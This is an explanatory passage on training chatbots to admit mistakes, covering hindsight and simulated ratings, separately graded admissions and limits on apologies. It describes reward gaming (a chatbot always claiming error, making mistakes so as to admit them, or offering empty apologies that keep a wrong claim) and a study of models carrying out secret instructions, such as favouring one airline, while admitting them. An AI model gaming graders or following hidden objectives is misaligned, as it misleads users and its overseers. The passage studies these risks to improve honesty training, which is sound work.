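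For a challenged answer, hindsight works by increasing the share of informed raters. If waiting raised that share from 20% to 60%, the reward gap in the invented example would go from −0.41 to +0.41. But many errors are never discovered. People soon find out that they bought the wrong television, but they may believe for years that Sydney is Australia's capital. In Liang's experiment, people who bought nothing received no new information before rating the chatbot again.

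Simulating the outcome avoids the wait, but the simulation has to be right about the facts. The simulated shop had a list of every product's features. For an open question, the simulator might share the chatbot's mistake. For example, if both gave Sydney as the capital of Australia, the simulated user would look up the answer and see the mistake confirmed.

### Rewarding the admission separately

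A third approach is to grade the admission separately from the answer, so that admitting a mistake doesn't lower the answer's score. For example, a chatbot might answer a question and then have to report whether its answer was right, earning one point for a correct report and nothing for an incorrect one. If it estimates a 30% chance that its answer was right, its expected score is 0.3 points for standing by the answer and 0.7 for admitting an error.

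The grader has to reward the chatbot for accurately saying it was right as well as for accurately saying it was wrong. If every admission earned a point, the chatbot would do best by always saying it was wrong. If only accurate admissions earned a point, it might do better by making mistakes so that it could admit them.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, used a similar balance in a simpler kind of training that uses examples and no separate reward. They wrote 385 factual questions and gave each a right and a wrong answer, making 770 short conversations. In each, the user asks whether the assistant's answer was true and the assistant replies honestly, so half of the replies admit an error and half confirm a correct answer.

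Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on conversations in which a model admits factual errors. They then gave the trained and original models unrelated tasks with secret instructions, such as booking only one airline's flights regardless of price. When questioned afterwards, the original model never admitted to a secret objective. The trained model almost always did, and it made false admissions in at most 1% of cases. So learning to admit factual errors can carry over to very different admissions.

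However, the trained model still carried out its secret instructions about as often as before. A chatbot could likewise learn to admit wrong answers when asked but still give them just as often. The training used neutral questions, so it also doesn't show what the model would do if an angry user insisted that a right answer was wrong. Nobody rated how much they liked the admissions, so it's unclear whether later training on approval would undo the habit.

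Rewarding admissions also risks teaching a model to make empty apologies. An apology is easy to produce and easy for a grader to detect, but checking whether the chatbot has withdrawn a wrong answer takes more work. Most of the apologetic replies that Alnasser and colleagues collected kept the original claim, so a grader that looked for "sorry" would reward many replies that conceded nothing.

Limiting the number of apologies would help only a little. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) uses such a limit for image captions, to stop a model from hedging everything to please the judge. Each caption gets an allowance of vague phrases, larger for longer captions, and every phrase beyond it cuts the reward by about 10%. A similar rule could discourage a chatbot from grovelling, but one apology followed by "The capital of Australia is Sydney" would fall within the allowance. To catch that error, the grader would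 have to check whether the reply names the right capital.
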